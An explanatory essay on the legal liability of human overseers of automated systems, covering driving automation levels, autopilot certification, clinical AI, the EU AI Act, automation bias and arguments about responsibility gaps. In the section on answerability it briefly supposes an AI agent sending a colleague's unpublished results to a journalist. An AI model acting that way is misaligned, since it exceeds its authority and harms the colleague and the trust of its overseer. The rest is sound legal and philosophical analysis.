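# Legal liability of human overseers and the moral crumple zone

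## Human overseers and the kinds of liability they face

Human overseers watch an automated system or check its output, and they may be legally liable when it fails. The most familiar example is a driver using lane-centring and adaptive cruise control, which together steer, brake and keep a distance from the vehicle in front. After forty minutes with little to do except watch the road, she and the car both fail to brake for a stationary lorry.

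When a partly automated car crashes, the blame may fall on the driver, the carmaker, or both in some proportion. The prospect of blame may also affect how overseers behave when nothing goes wrong. It could make them more careful, or only more self-protective. A driver can do little to protect herself except watch the road or switch the system off. A doctor or official who signs off on a machine's recommendation has more options, such as agreeing with the machine because agreement is easier to defend afterwards.

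Philippine law assumes a human driver at all times, according to Tort (2026) in *Regulating and insuring automated driving*. He describes a Tesla that parks itself while its owner sits in the driver's seat, having only pressed a button. If the car hit another vehicle, he writes, the law would put the owner at fault. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, named the pattern that such rules can produce. A moral crumple zone is a human operator who absorbs the blame for a system's failure despite having limited control over it, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision.

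### Operating, monitoring and approving

An overseer is a person whose job or legal duty is to watch an automated system or review its output, and who has some power to intervene. A passenger who watches the road in a driverless taxi is not an overseer, because nobody expects her to steer.

An operator controls a machine's actions moment by moment. A monitor lets the machine act and steps in when it errs. The safety driver in the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in March 2018 was a monitor. Elish describes her job as watching the car's systems and taking over in an emergency. An approver decides whether a machine's proposal takes effect, like a doctor who reads a diagnostic program's recommendation and signs the treatment order.

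A machine keeps running when its monitor stops paying attention, but a recommendation that needs approval waits in a queue until someone clicks on it. The danger for approvers is that clicking becomes a habit. Lawton, Morgan and colleagues (2024), in *Clinicians risk becoming 'liability sinks' for artificial intelligence*, worry that doctors who use AI advice will absorb legal liability for errors they have limited control over.

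An overseer does not have to be near the machine. Germany allows driverless vehicles in defined areas if a human provides "technical supervision", which Tort notes can happen from outside the vehicle. The main technical standard for driving automation distinguishes two remote roles, according to ADAS & Autonomous Vehicle International. A remote driver operates the car, while a remote assistant only gives it information or advice when it gets stuck.

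### Levels 2 and 3 of driving automation

That standard, J3016, sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 (warnings and momentary help) to 5 (a car that drives itself everywhere). The most important boundary for liability is between Level 2 and Level 3.

Level 2 covers systems that steer and control speed at the same time. Engineers call this partial driving automation and reserve "driver assistance" for Level 1, where the system does only one of the two, but lawyers and journalists commonly use "driver assistance" for Level 2 as well. *SAE J3016 Levels of Driving Automation* (2021), a one-page chart from SAE International, the engineering association that maintains the standard, states that "You are driving" even with your feet off the pedals. The standard counts the driver as the operator even while she is only monitoring, and she must supervise constantly and steer or brake whenever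 safety requires it.

*Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems for on-road motor vehicles* defines people's roles by what they are expected to do under the system's design, regardless of what they actually do. A driver who stops watching the road while using adaptive cruise control is still the driver.

At Level 3, or conditional automation, the system drives under set conditions, such as in a motorway traffic jam. The human may look away but must take over on request. *Levels of Automation*, a summary from the American road-safety regulator NHTSA, describes Level 2 as "You drive, you monitor" and Level 3 as "System drives", with the human available to take over.

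Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* and the Chinese draft traffic law described in *China shifts autonomous driving liability to automakers in draft traffic law* (Huang, 2026) both lift some liability from the person in the driver's seat while the car is driving itself. The relevant part of the British Act was not yet in force when it passed.

The hard part of Level 3 automation is the handover from the system to the human. UN Regulation No. 157, which governs automated lane-keeping, requires at least ten seconds for it. If the request comes too late, or the human fails to respond, both the manufacturer and the "driver" may face claims, according to National Law Review's *Self-Driving Vehicles*, and some carmakers have pulled back from Level 3 for that reason. The human may also have to take over without a request after a mechanical failure unrelated to the system, according to Alliance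 for Automotive Innovation's *Level 3 Automated Driving*, a paper from the carmakers' trade association. The limits of this duty are rather unclear, because the human may look away from the road but must still notice a burst tyre.

Switzerland has permitted motorway pilot systems since March 2025, but Mondaq's *Who Is Liable When The Car Steers Itself?* found no series-production vehicle with an approved system on the Swiss market. Most people who oversee a car today do so with Level 2 automation.

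### Responsibility, accountability and liability

Philosophers and lawyers distinguish three ideas that people merge in everyday speech, and a single case can show the difference. *Diffused responsibility*, a paper on AI in clinical decisions, describes a hypothetical clinician who relies on a "digital tumor board", a system that recommends cancer treatment. The system recommends surgery over radiotherapy, she follows the recommendation, and the patient, whose general health made surgery risky, suffers serious harm. In one variant, she disagrees with the recommendation but follows it because, in her experience, the system has always been right.

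Moral responsibility concerns whether the clinician deserves blame. According to *Artificial intelligence in health care*, many philosophers set two conditions that go back to Aristotle. She must have had control over the decision, and she must have understood it and its likely consequences well enough. She is not excused if she lost control through her own recklessness or was ignorant through her own negligence. She plainly had formal control, since she could have refused the recommendation, but it is harder to say how well she understood it.

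In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, Bovens defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, in which the actor must explain and justify her conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. For a clinician, the forum could be her head of department, a professional association, a court or a journalist. Bovens requires only that consequences be possible, so a clinician who defends her choice before a review meeting and returns to work with her colleagues' approval has still given an account.

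Liability is exposure to a legal sanction after harm, such as damages, criminal punishment or the loss of a licence. It does not always match moral responsibility. A hospital may have to pay for a clinician's mistake even though its managers did nothing wrong, while a driver who texts for an hour and hits nobody has behaved badly but owes no damages.

### The forms of liability

Of the six forms of liability that matter here, product liability and vicarious liability fall on companies. They affect the overseer mainly by giving the victim someone else to sue.

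Under criminal liability, the state prosecutes the overseer and a court may imprison them. When Elish wrote, the Uber safety driver faced a possible charge of vehicular manslaughter. Prosecutors can also wrongly charge people because they trust a machine over a person. Between 1999 and 2015 the British Post Office wrongly prosecuted more than 700 subpostmasters, who ran its local branches, for theft and false accounting. TechTarget's *What is automation bias* traces the prosecutions to miscalculations in Horizon, the Post Office's accounting software. The subpostmasters were not hired to oversee Horizon, but they were the people closest to its errors.

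A defendant found liable for negligence in a civil case has to compensate the victim. The claimant must prove that the defendant owed her a duty of care, failed to meet it, and thereby caused her a loss. The National Law Review lists these elements as duty, breach, causation and damages. A driver who did not brake for a lorry is a typical defendant.

Product liability falls on the manufacturer of a defective product. The defect may be in the design, in the making of a particular item, or in a failure to warn. A carmaker may face a design claim if its driver assistance can be used on roads its engineers never intended it for, and a warning claim if its manual obscures the system's limits.

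Vicarious liability makes an employer pay for wrongs that its employees commit at work. *A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care* describes a junior doctor in a busy emergency department who follows the department's guideline and consults its new AI system about a patient with chest pain. If she negligently sent the patient home on the system's advice, the patient would in many countries claim against the hospital, which has the money, rather than the doctor.

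The body that licenses a profession can discipline its members. A bar authority, for example, can suspend a lawyer who files a brief full of cases that a chatbot invented, even if the client lost nothing. An employer can dismiss an overseer without going through a court or regulator, though employment law may limit this. A firm that tests self-driving cars can dismiss a safety driver after a cabin camera records her watching videos, even if nothing went wrong on the shift. Dismissal is not strictly a liability for harm, but a paid overseer may well fear it more than a lawsuit.

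One accident can expose an overseer to several kinds of liability at once, with different standards of proof. A criminal conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt, whereas a civil jury normally needs to find only that a claim is more likely than not to be true. An overseer can therefore avoid conviction and still have to pay damages.

### Fault, causation and percentages

In negligence law, fault means taking less care than a reasonable person would have taken in the same position. The standard applies to conduct, so a driver who tried her best but looked away too long is still at fault.

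The simplest test of causation is whether the harm would have happened without the conduct. This test is awkward to apply to a monitor, because her wrong is a failure to act. A court must ask whether an attentive person in her seat could have seen the danger and acted in time. If not, her inattention did not cause the crash, even if cabin video shows she was distracted.

More than one cause can pass this test. Comparative fault then applies, and the jury or judge divides responsibility for the damage among the parties by percentage.

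In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot, Tesla's Level 2 system. He dropped his phone, bent down to look for it, and went through an intersection at about 62 miles per hour (Insurance Journal, 2026). The car hit a parked Chevrolet, killed Naibel Benavides, 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. In August 2025 a federal jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. McGee's distraction was a but-for cause, and according to Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025), the verdict suggests that the jury also accepted the case against Autopilot's design, which was that Tesla had not limited the system to suitable roads and had done too little to keep drivers attentive.

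The jury set compensatory damages, which cover the loss, at $129 million, according to Autobody News' *Tesla Ordered to Pay Part of $329M Award in Autopilot Verdict*. Tesla's 33% share is about $42.6 million. Tesla also owes $200 million in punitive damages, which punish the defendant and which the percentages did not reduce, for a total of about $242.6 million. The other 67% of the compensatory damages, about $86.4 million, is McGee's share. He was not a defendant because he had already settled with the victims, and the judgment does not make Tesla cover his part.

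The trial judge upheld the verdict in February 2026. Tesla has since asked the federal appeals court to vacate it, arguing that the driver's recklessness, not a defect, caused the crash (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*).

The same percentages have a very different effect when the injured person is the driver, and Marquette University Law School notes that the driver died in most fatal Autopilot crashes. Suppose a driver loses $300,000 and a jury assigns 67 percent of the fault to her and 33 percent to the manufacturer. In most American states she collects nothing from the manufacturer, but in states that only reduce the award by her share of the fault, she collects $99,000.

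### Automation bias

Whether an overseer was at fault often depends on why she missed a problem. One common reason is automation bias, which psychologists first studied in aviation and health care. It is the use of an automated cue as a substitute for one's own checking, and it displaces vigilance, which is sustained attention to rare signals that something is wrong. People may favour the system's suggestion even when other information contradicts it (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024, *AI Safety and Automation Bias*). Automation bias leads to two kinds of mistake. In an omission error, the person misses a problem because the machine did not flag it, as when a driver takes a quiet dashboard to mean a clear road. In a commission error, the person follows a machine's wrong instruction, as the clinician did with the tumor board. Monitors are more exposed to omission errors and approvers to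 commission errors, though either can make both.

*A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care* reports that heavy workload, complicated tasks, lack of time and trust in the system all make automation bias, which is not the same as laziness, more likely. Countermeasures reduce it without reliably removing it. *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery* raises the concern that the fluent recommendations of large language models make it take more effort to think of an alternative. This creates a difficulty for negligence law, which compares the overseer with a careful person. A careful person with the same queue of patients and a system that had always been right before might have approved the same mistake.

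## How oversight rules and liability law reach the operator

A court can judge whether an overseer was careful only if she had a duty to take care. For pilots, that duty is explicit. The pilot in command is "directly responsible" for the operation of the aircraft and is the "final authority" over it, according to the eCFR's text of the American rule 14 CFR 91.3, *Responsibility and authority of the pilot in command*. The rule has no exception for autopilot use.

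The rule also lets the pilot break other flight rules in an emergency, as far as she needs to, though the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can ask her for a written report afterwards. Elish objects that software now controls the aircraft for most of a typical flight, while the pilot's responsibility has stayed the same. Elish adds that courts have consistently upheld the pilot's authority as the basis for deciding who is liable. eCFR's *Remote pilot in command* gives drone pilots the same duty, making them directly responsible for the whole unmanned system, including both the aircraft and the control equipment.

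14 CFR 91.3 makes the pilot "directly responsible" for the flight, but others can be responsible too. The 2014 edition of the airline rules (GPO, 2014) makes the pilot responsible for the safety of everyone on board and the airline responsible for operational control, meaning decisions to start, conduct or end a flight. The FAA can enforce 14 CFR 91.3 by suspending or revoking a pilot's licence, but the rule doesn't set damages. Families who sue after a crash rely on ordinary liability law and can sue the airline and the manufacturer as well as the pilot. The pilot does tend to attract attention first. *Pilot In Command* (Reigel, 2005), an article by an aviation lawyer, describes the pilot's actions as a primary area of investigation after an accident.

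### How an autopilot passes its test

According to Elish, an autopilot counts as working correctly as long as the pilot gets a specified amount of time to take control. She cites FAA guidance for small aircraft, but the rule for airliners has a similar assumption. Under the airliner rule, an autopilot must not create dangerous loads or dangerous changes of flight path, even when it malfunctions, but the standard "assumes that the pilot begins corrective action within a reasonable period of time" (eCFR, *Flight guidance system*).

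The FAA's *Approval of Flight Guidance Systems* (2014) explains how manufacturers can test this. They simulate a fault under the most critical conditions, such as the worst combination of weight, speed and altitude. The test pilot waits until a pilot could be expected to recognise the problem, normally at least one second after a sudden fault. Before acting, she waits another three seconds in climb, cruise or descent, or one second on approach, when the FAA assumes that she is monitoring carefully. Below about 80 feet, just before landing, the FAA assumes no delay. The autopilot passes if she can then return the aircraft to normal flight by hand without a dangerous manoeuvre or excessive force. The FAA (1968) already used the three-second figure in a circular on automatic pilots.

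A design can therefore pass certification while depending on a pilot who reacts quickly. If a crew later takes thirty seconds to react to the same fault, the autopilot has still behaved as certified, and the only departure from the plan is the crew's late reaction. The three seconds also start only when the pilot recognises the fault, and recognising it may be the hardest part. The FAA accepts that during a slow drift in cruise, a crew may not notice the aircraft's sideways movement for "a significant period of time" unless an alert detects it.

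Elish's conclusion that no certification covers failures in the interaction between pilot and automation is too strong for newer airliners. Since 2006 the American rule has required controls, indications and alerts that minimise crew error and confusion, along with a distinct warning when the autopilot disengages. The FAA also expects pilots to take part in a thorough evaluation of the human-machine interface. EASA, the European aviation regulator, proposed matching rules, partly in response to a 1994 crash at Nagoya in which the crew and the autopilot worked against each other. Still, the reactions of test pilots who know a fault is coming are a poor guide to how a tired crew would react at night.

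In American product liability law, a jury may still find a certified design defective, because compliance with a safety regulation is usually only evidence that the design was reasonable.

### The driver's duty to stay in control

Traffic law gives drivers a similar duty, though they lack a pilot's training and have no second pilot to help. Under the 1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, which many countries outside the United States have joined, a driver must at all times be able to control her vehicle. Since an amendment took effect in 2016, a driver-assistance system has been compatible with this duty if it meets international technical rules or if the driver can override it or switch it off. The driver's ability to override the system can thus make it lawful while keeping her responsible for what it does.

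American traffic codes impose duties on drivers, such as a ban on careless driving, and the police can charge a driver with breaking them even if nobody is hurt. If somebody is hurt, the offence can also help the victim's civil claim. In many states, an unexcused breach of a safety rule is negligence in itself, or negligence per se, if the rule was meant to prevent that kind of accident. The victim still has to prove causation and loss, but doesn't have to argue about what a reasonable driver would have done.

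A Level 2 driver has no takeover period comparable to the pilot's three seconds, because the system is designed for a driver who is already supervising. She also has much less time to react, since a car travelling at 70 miles per hour covers about 94 metres in three seconds.

### What a reasonable user can notice

A loan officer or radiologist who uses AI may have no rule as specific as the pilot's, only the general duty to take reasonable care. Andrew Selbst, an American law professor, argued in *Negligence and AI's Human Users* (2020) that negligence law fits such people badly. Most AI outside robotics helps people make decisions and does not act on its own, so when someone is harmed, the claim may be against the user, which depends on what she could have foreseen.

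A radiologist who uses a program to read scans can foresee that it will make errors, but not which ones. She may know that it is wrong in one case out of 200 without knowing which patient's result is wrong. If the program overlooked a tumour that an ordinary radiologist would have seen, she was careless not to see it. But if it misjudged a risk from a pattern that no human can perceive, a careful radiologist would have made the same mistake.

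The operator could check every case from scratch. In negligence cases, American courts sometimes weigh the burden of a precaution against the probability of harm multiplied by its size. If a full check takes ten minutes, she would spend more than 33 hours for each error she could catch. That may be worth it to catch a missed cancer but not a misfiled form. If the hospital has given her three minutes per scan, a full check may also be impossible, and the hospital's staffing may be the more obvious negligence.

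Selbst identifies three further problems. People have a limited capacity to interact with AI; for example, they have limited attention for supervising a car that rarely errs. AI also brings new security vulnerabilities into decisions that did not previously involve software. Its errors may affect some groups more than others, which is hard to detect from one person's case. He suggests that an approach not based on individual fault would likely work better.

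If Selbst is right, negligence law often poses the opposite danger to a moral crumple zone. The user escapes liability because she could not have noticed the error, and the victim gets nothing unless she can sue someone else. Courts can partly address this by examining the decision to rely on the system at all. A doctor who used a system on patients it was not designed for, or ignored a warning about its limits, could be negligent even if the particular error was invisible. California's AB 316 also prevents developers and users of AI from arguing in their defense that it caused the harm autonomously, though the victim must still prove the rest of her case.

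### The doctor between manufacturer and patient

For prescription drugs and many medical devices, the learned intermediary rule in American law means a manufacturer can meet its duty to warn by giving an adequate warning to the doctor, who is better placed to weigh the risk for a particular patient and explain it.

Suppose a patient has a stroke after taking a drug and sues the manufacturer because nobody told her about the risk. If the manufacturer adequately warned her doctor, her failure-to-warn claim fails. She may be left with a claim against the doctor for prescribing the drug carelessly or not passing on the warning. Even if the warning was inadequate, her claim against the manufacturer can fail on causation if the doctor already knew about the risk and would have prescribed the drug anyway.

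The rule does not protect a manufacturer if its warning was inadequate and the inadequacy made a difference, or if its product had a manufacturing defect. It also does not make the doctor negligent, since she may have had good reasons to prescribe the drug and may have explained the risk properly.

A developer of diagnostic AI could try the same defence by warning hospitals that its program may miss small tumours. It is unclear how far American courts would accept this. They have disagreed about whether software is a product, whereas the EU's revised Product Liability Directive expressly treats it as one. The reason for the rule is also weaker here, because a doctor can judge whether a drug's known side effects matter for a patient with a weak heart, but she may have no way to judge whether a program's general error rate matters for the scan in front of her.

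American device regulation depends on the doctor's judgement in a similar way. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device if doctors can independently review the basis for its recommendations and do not primarily rely on them. It would be harder for a doctor using such software to explain that she relied on it because she had no time to check.

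### What the EU AI Act requires around the overseer

The EU AI Act puts its main oversight duties on the organisations that supply and use high-risk AI systems, rather than on the individual overseer. Such systems include those that select job applicants, assess creditworthiness or form part of a medical device. Under Article 14, the provider, the company that develops the system or puts its name on it, must design it so that people can oversee it effectively. The design must let overseers understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override it, stop it and remain aware of automation bias. Under Article 26(2), the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

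A provider or deployer that breaks these rules faces a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover. The Act does not fine an employee who approves recommendations without reading them. Article 99, which sets the fines, applies to "operators", but the Act uses this word for providers, deployers, importers and similar businesses, not for the person at the controls. A self-employed doctor could still be fined, because an individual who uses AI professionally can be a deployer. A private motorist is not a deployer, and cars and aircraft mostly fall under their own safety legislation.

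The two articles answer part of the moral crumple zone problem. Gaube, Langer and colleagues warn in *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) that badly designed oversight gives people responsibility without the agency to prevent harm. In their account, an overseer can intervene only if she understands that something is wrong and has enough control to act. A deployer that names a junior employee as overseer but gives her no power to reject a recommendation would not give her the "authority" that Article 26 requires.

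Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) point out in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that only the provider has an explicit duty concerning automation bias, although the bias occurs in the deployer's workplace. The provider controls the interface and the instructions, while the deployer controls the workload, the training and the working environment. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that Article 26 should be read as giving deployers a similar duty for the causes under their control. They also fear that providers will simply notify overseers that automation bias exists. An employer or prosecutor could later use such a notice against the overseer as evidence that she had been warned.

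Laux and Ruschemeier prefer an interpretation under which oversight must work in practice. An overseer's automation bias could then be evidence that the provider or deployer had failed in its duty, whereas human error is usually used to show that the machine or the company was not at fault.

Automation bias would be difficult to prove, because one bad decision rarely shows bias and recreating the working conditions in an experiment is expensive. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on experts, who could examine the instructions given to overseers and the time stamps on their decisions. A log of 300 approvals at four seconds each would suggest that the overseer was not reading the cases, but it would not by itself show whether the overseer was lazy or the employer had set an impossible quota.

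Sometimes it is unclear whether the overseer made a mistake. Laux and Ruschemeier discuss a hiring system whose provider aims for every group's selection rate to be at least 80% of the highest group's rate. From ten men and ten women, the system picks four men and three women. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, below the provider's threshold, but with so few applicants an overseer might reasonably judge the result fair. If she approves it, a court would struggle to tell automation bias from a defensible judgement.

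Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed these duties. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment and credit, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products such as medical devices, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) confirms that the delay covers deployers as well as providers.

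The rules take effect on fixed dates, whether or not technical standards are ready. Many systems already in use by then will remain exempt unless their design changes significantly, though separate provisions cover systems for public authorities. Two overseers doing the same job could therefore have different protection because one employer bought its software earlier.

The Omnibus also softened the general duty to teach staff about AI. Organisations must support their staff's AI literacy but need not guarantee that each person reaches a sufficient level. The stricter competence and training requirements for overseers of high-risk systems remain, according to Mondaq's *The Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force Today* (2026).

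### What an overseer's lapse could mean in court or at work

Because the Act does not penalise the employed overseer, the legal consequences of her lapse would come mainly from national law. Suppose a bank employee approves an AI system's wrongful rejection of a loan application, and the applicant's business fails. The applicant could sue, arguing that the bank did not train the employee or give her time to check. The bank could respond with a signed training record and evidence that she had full authority to reject the recommendation. This evidence may help the bank rebut a claim that it organised oversight poorly, but it does not normally remove the bank's liability for its employee's negligence.

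The same documents would matter if the bank dismissed her. The bank could use the assignment to show that checking was her job, and the training record to show that she knew how to do it. She could answer that other employees approved cases at the same speed, or that her manager reprimanded people who overrode the system too often.

Prosecutors would often need to prove more than an ordinary lapse of care, because many offences involving accidental death require gross negligence or recklessness. An overseer who watched a film while a machine worked near people would be much easier to prosecute than one who missed the 300th alert of a shift. An overseer's training could make it harder to claim ignorance of the danger, while an unreasonable workload could support the defence. Courts have not tested how Articles 14 and 26 would affect such cases, since the duties do not yet apply.

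### Who pays and who is punished

Compensation and punishment often fall on different people. Under vicarious liability, an employed overseer's employer or its insurer usually pays compensation for her negligence. A private driver has no employer to pay for her, but compulsory insurance normally covers much of what she owes to other people, up to the limits of her policy.

The employer may sometimes try to recover the damages from the employee. In *Lister v Romford Ice and Cold Storage* (1957), an English lorry driver negligently injured his father, a fellow employee. The employer was vicariously liable, and its insurer then recovered the damages from the driver in the employer's name. The decision caused such concern that British insurers agreed not to pursue these claims except in cases of collusion or wilful misconduct. German employment law limits such claims directly. An employee generally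 pays nothing for slight negligence, shares the loss for ordinary negligence and may have to pay in full for gross negligence.

Employers cannot take on an overseer's prison sentence, driving ban or loss of a medical licence. They can pay for a lawyer, but they can also dismiss the overseer, sometimes to show regulators or customers that they have dealt with the problem. Even a payment made by someone else can appear on the overseer's record. In the United States, an insurer that settles a malpractice claim for a doctor must report the payment to the National Practitioner Data Bank, which hospitals check before hiring. If the settlement names only the hospital, there may be no report about the doctor.

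Publicity can put blame on an operator without a court case. Days after the Uber crash in Arizona, the local police chief told a reporter that the company was probably not at fault. Elish notes that news coverage quickly focused on the driver. A preliminary report two months later described software failures.

The claim that the law blames the operator is therefore accurate about the duties of pilots and of drivers using Level 2 systems, and about sanctions that only an individual can suffer. It is less accurate about compensation, since the victim can often recover from an employer, an insurer or a manufacturer, and negligence law excuses mistakes that a reasonable overseer could not have noticed. It is mostly wrong about the AI Act's fines. Elish wrote about public perceptions of blame, particularly in the United States, and not about specific theories of legal liability, but she argues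 that these perceptions can influence the law through press coverage and official accident reports. They may also stop people from using rights they already have. An injured driver who believes the crash was her own fault may never ask a lawyer whether the carmaker owes her anything.

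## The case for holding the overseer liable

The law already imposes duties on pilots, drivers and other overseers, and some people think it should. *Responsibility and Automated Decision-Making* (Blog of the APA, 2023) reproduces a slide from a 1979 IBM presentation, which states that "a computer can never be held accountable" and therefore must never make a management decision. On this view, a person must answer for every important decision, even if a machine did most of the work.

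Few writers defend liability for overseers outright. The best arguments for it come from people working on related questions, such as autonomous weapons and interface design, some of whom would reject the conclusion. In the most defensible version, as in negligence law, an overseer is liable only if she took less care than her role required, and a court can hold the manufacturer or employer liable too.

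### Deterrence

The deterrence argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The overseer is often the last person who can prevent the harm.
2. She will take more care if carelessness could cost her money, her licence or her freedom.
3. The extra care prevents more harm than it costs.
4. Therefore, the law should make careless overseers liable.

Suppose a driver using a Level 2 system would pay $2 to read her messages on a trip. Reading them adds a 1 in 100,000 chance of a crash that would cost someone else $1 million. The expected harm is $10, five times what the messages are worth to her, but a selfish driver would read them anyway because someone else bears the harm. If she had to pay for the crash, reading them would cost her $10 on average, so she would have a reason to put the phone away. The manufacturer can add alarms and cameras, but it cannot watch the road for her.

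Insurance weakens the incentive that liability gives drivers to be careful, but it doesn't remove the fear of prison or a driving ban. Drivers also risk their own lives, so the threat of liability may add little to their caution. It could matter more for a doctor or loan officer, whose mistakes don't put her in physical danger.

The main objection is that an overseer cannot always choose to be more careful. *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* (Cummings, 2006) describes American soldiers who had ten seconds to veto decisions by the Patriot missile system during the Iraq war. Their displays were confusing and often wrong, and the soldiers admitted they lacked training. The system shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three people. The threat of prison would not have given the soldiers more time or better displays.

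Defenders can reply that the law should punish only the choices an overseer controls. A driver can leave a dropped phone on the floor, and a doctor can refuse to use a program on patients it was not designed for. Tesla's argument that a reckless driver caused the Key Largo crash fits this narrower rule. But the rule would not deter lapses by people who try to pay attention and fail, which may be the more common problem in a well-run workplace.

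### Answerability and the responsibility gap

Liability may also matter to victims who want to know why they were harmed. *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) argues that learning machines can leave nobody to answer them. The operator of an ordinary machine is responsible as long as it works as its manual describes, because the manual tells her what to expect and so gives her control. A man who burns down his house while using a candle normally is responsible for the fire, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes.

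A learning machine can change its own rules during use. Matthias imagines a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and leaves an executive waiting for half an hour. He misses a meeting, which costs a lot of money. The manufacturer could not have predicted this. Matthias calls such cases a responsibility gap, because nobody had enough control over the machine to be responsible for what it did.

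In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) applies the same worry to war. He imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender. Its programmers could not predict the decision, and its commander did not make it. Punishing the aircraft would make no sense unless it could suffer. Yet the families have a right to know why the soldiers died and who is responsible, and Sparrow thinks denying them this treats the dead like vermin.

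These ideas support an argument for having a responsible overseer:

1. When someone suffers a serious harm, a responsible person owes them or their family an explanation.
2. A machine cannot take responsibility, and its designers often cannot foresee what it will do.
3. An overseer who can approve or stop the machine's actions can explain why she let them happen.
4. Therefore, machines that can cause serious harm should have an overseer who answers for what she lets them do.

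Neither Matthias nor Sparrow draws this conclusion. Matthias considers having an expert check the results of a program that diagnoses lung cancer, but the program was meant for places with no expert. Sparrow accepts that human approval would avoid the problem for a while, but he expects combat to become too fast for it and concludes that using fully autonomous weapons would be unethical. His point about speed matters less for a bank, which can let a loan application wait a day.

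A harder objection is that the overseer may have no useful explanation. If a program estimated a patient's risk from a pattern that no human can perceive, the doctor can only tell the family that she trusted the program. Sparrow raises a similar problem about commanders. Blaming an officer for a target the weapon selected would give the victims' families a culprit, but it would be unfair to the officer.

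One reply is that a person can owe an explanation without deserving blame. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, defend "strict moral answerability", which applies regardless of fault because the person had an earlier chance to take precautions. They imagine a research leader whose AI agent handles dozens of messages an hour. She cannot review each one without losing the benefit of the agent, but she can set its rules beforehand and inspect its logs afterwards. If it sent a colleague's unpublished results to a journalist, she would owe the colleague an explanation, even if her rules had been sensible.

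This reply works best for someone who chose the system and set its rules. A bank clerk who reviews loan decisions usually did neither, so it was her managers who could have taken precautions earlier. Strict answerability is also a moral idea, and owing an explanation is a much lighter burden than owing damages. It would more easily justify making an overseer give evidence to an inquiry than suing her.

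### Doubts about the gap

Daniel Tigard argues in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* that AI does not create a responsibility gap. *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (Danaher, 2022) summarises his argument in two cases. If we can trace the harm to a responsible human, there is no gap. If we cannot, and the machine is not a fitting target for blame either, the demand for someone to blame was mistaken, so there is still no gap.

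If Tigard is right, we should not appoint an overseer merely to have someone to blame, but his argument still allows liability for harms we can trace to the overseer. Danaher also describes the philosopher Sven Nyholm's proposal that people can be responsible for machines they supervise, as they can be for people they supervise, without controlling the immediate cause of the harm. The law has long dealt with people who direct the actions of others, according to IEET's *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap*. However, a manager who gives orders has more influence than a monitor who can only press a stop button, so tracing responsibility this way may lead to the overseer's boss.

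Defenders can also say that Tigard's argument concerns whom to blame after a harm, whereas a hospital must decide beforehand whether a doctor will review a program's advice. Patients may reasonably prefer a hospital where someone has to give reasons. *Technological Answerability and the Severance Problem* describes expressing disapproval as also a way to seek an apology and a change in behaviour, which a victim might want even if nobody deserves punishment.

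Danaher accepts that responsibility gaps exist but thinks we should sometimes welcome them. He describes a doctor who has two patients, aged 80 and 50, and can save only one. Whichever she chooses, she may feel she has wronged the other, and people may blame her unfairly. Letting a machine decide could spare her this burden, but only if we do not hold her responsible for its choice. Danaher warns that rushing to find a responsible human could create a moral crumple zone.

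His argument covers only some decisions, as he acknowledges. A driver who fails to brake for a lorry faces no conflict between two obligations, and neither does a radiologist who overlooks a visible tumour. Even in the case of the two patients, someone chose the rule the machine applies. The family could reasonably ask that person to defend it without asking the doctor on duty to feel guilty about the result.

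### Agency and the moral buffer

The agency argument is that overseers should be liable so that they keep using their judgement. Its premises are that automation makes people feel less responsible for their decisions, that people who feel less responsible are more likely to let the machine decide, and that having to answer for a decision makes it feel like their own again.

Cummings, then an engineering professor at MIT, argues that an interface or an automated recommendation can create a "moral buffer" that lets people separate themselves from the consequences of their actions. Part of the effect comes from physical and emotional distance, as when a soldier launches a missile from over 1,000 miles away and sees a screen, not the people it kills. Cummings also criticises a military planning tool whose help feature was a cheerful cartoon dog, which she thinks could make it easier to forget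 that the plan would kill people.

She supports the point about distance with Stanley Milgram's experiments, in which volunteers believed they were giving another person electric shocks. In her account, 35% refused when the victim was in a remote place and 70% refused when he was in sight. The 70% figure comes from a version in which the volunteers also had to hold the victim's hand on the shock plate, so sight alone probably made less difference than this. The experiments also involved a human authority and no computer.

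The machine's apparent authority can add to the buffer. Hospitals use a system called APACHE to estimate when further treatment would be futile. Its designers recommended that doctors use it only for consultation, but Cummings fears that overworked staff could come to follow a system that is usually right, and tell themselves that the computer decided to turn off life support. She gives no evidence that this had happened. A study she cites found that computer science students held computers partly responsible for errors, but it interviewed only 29 people, all men.

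Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, help explain why deferring to a machine might be wrong as well as risky. A pilot who never looks at the instruments that contradict the autopilot is plausibly negligent, but one who sees the contradiction and follows the autopilot anyway has let the machine's authority replace her judgement. They argue that in high-stakes work this undermines both her autonomy and her duty to judge for herself.

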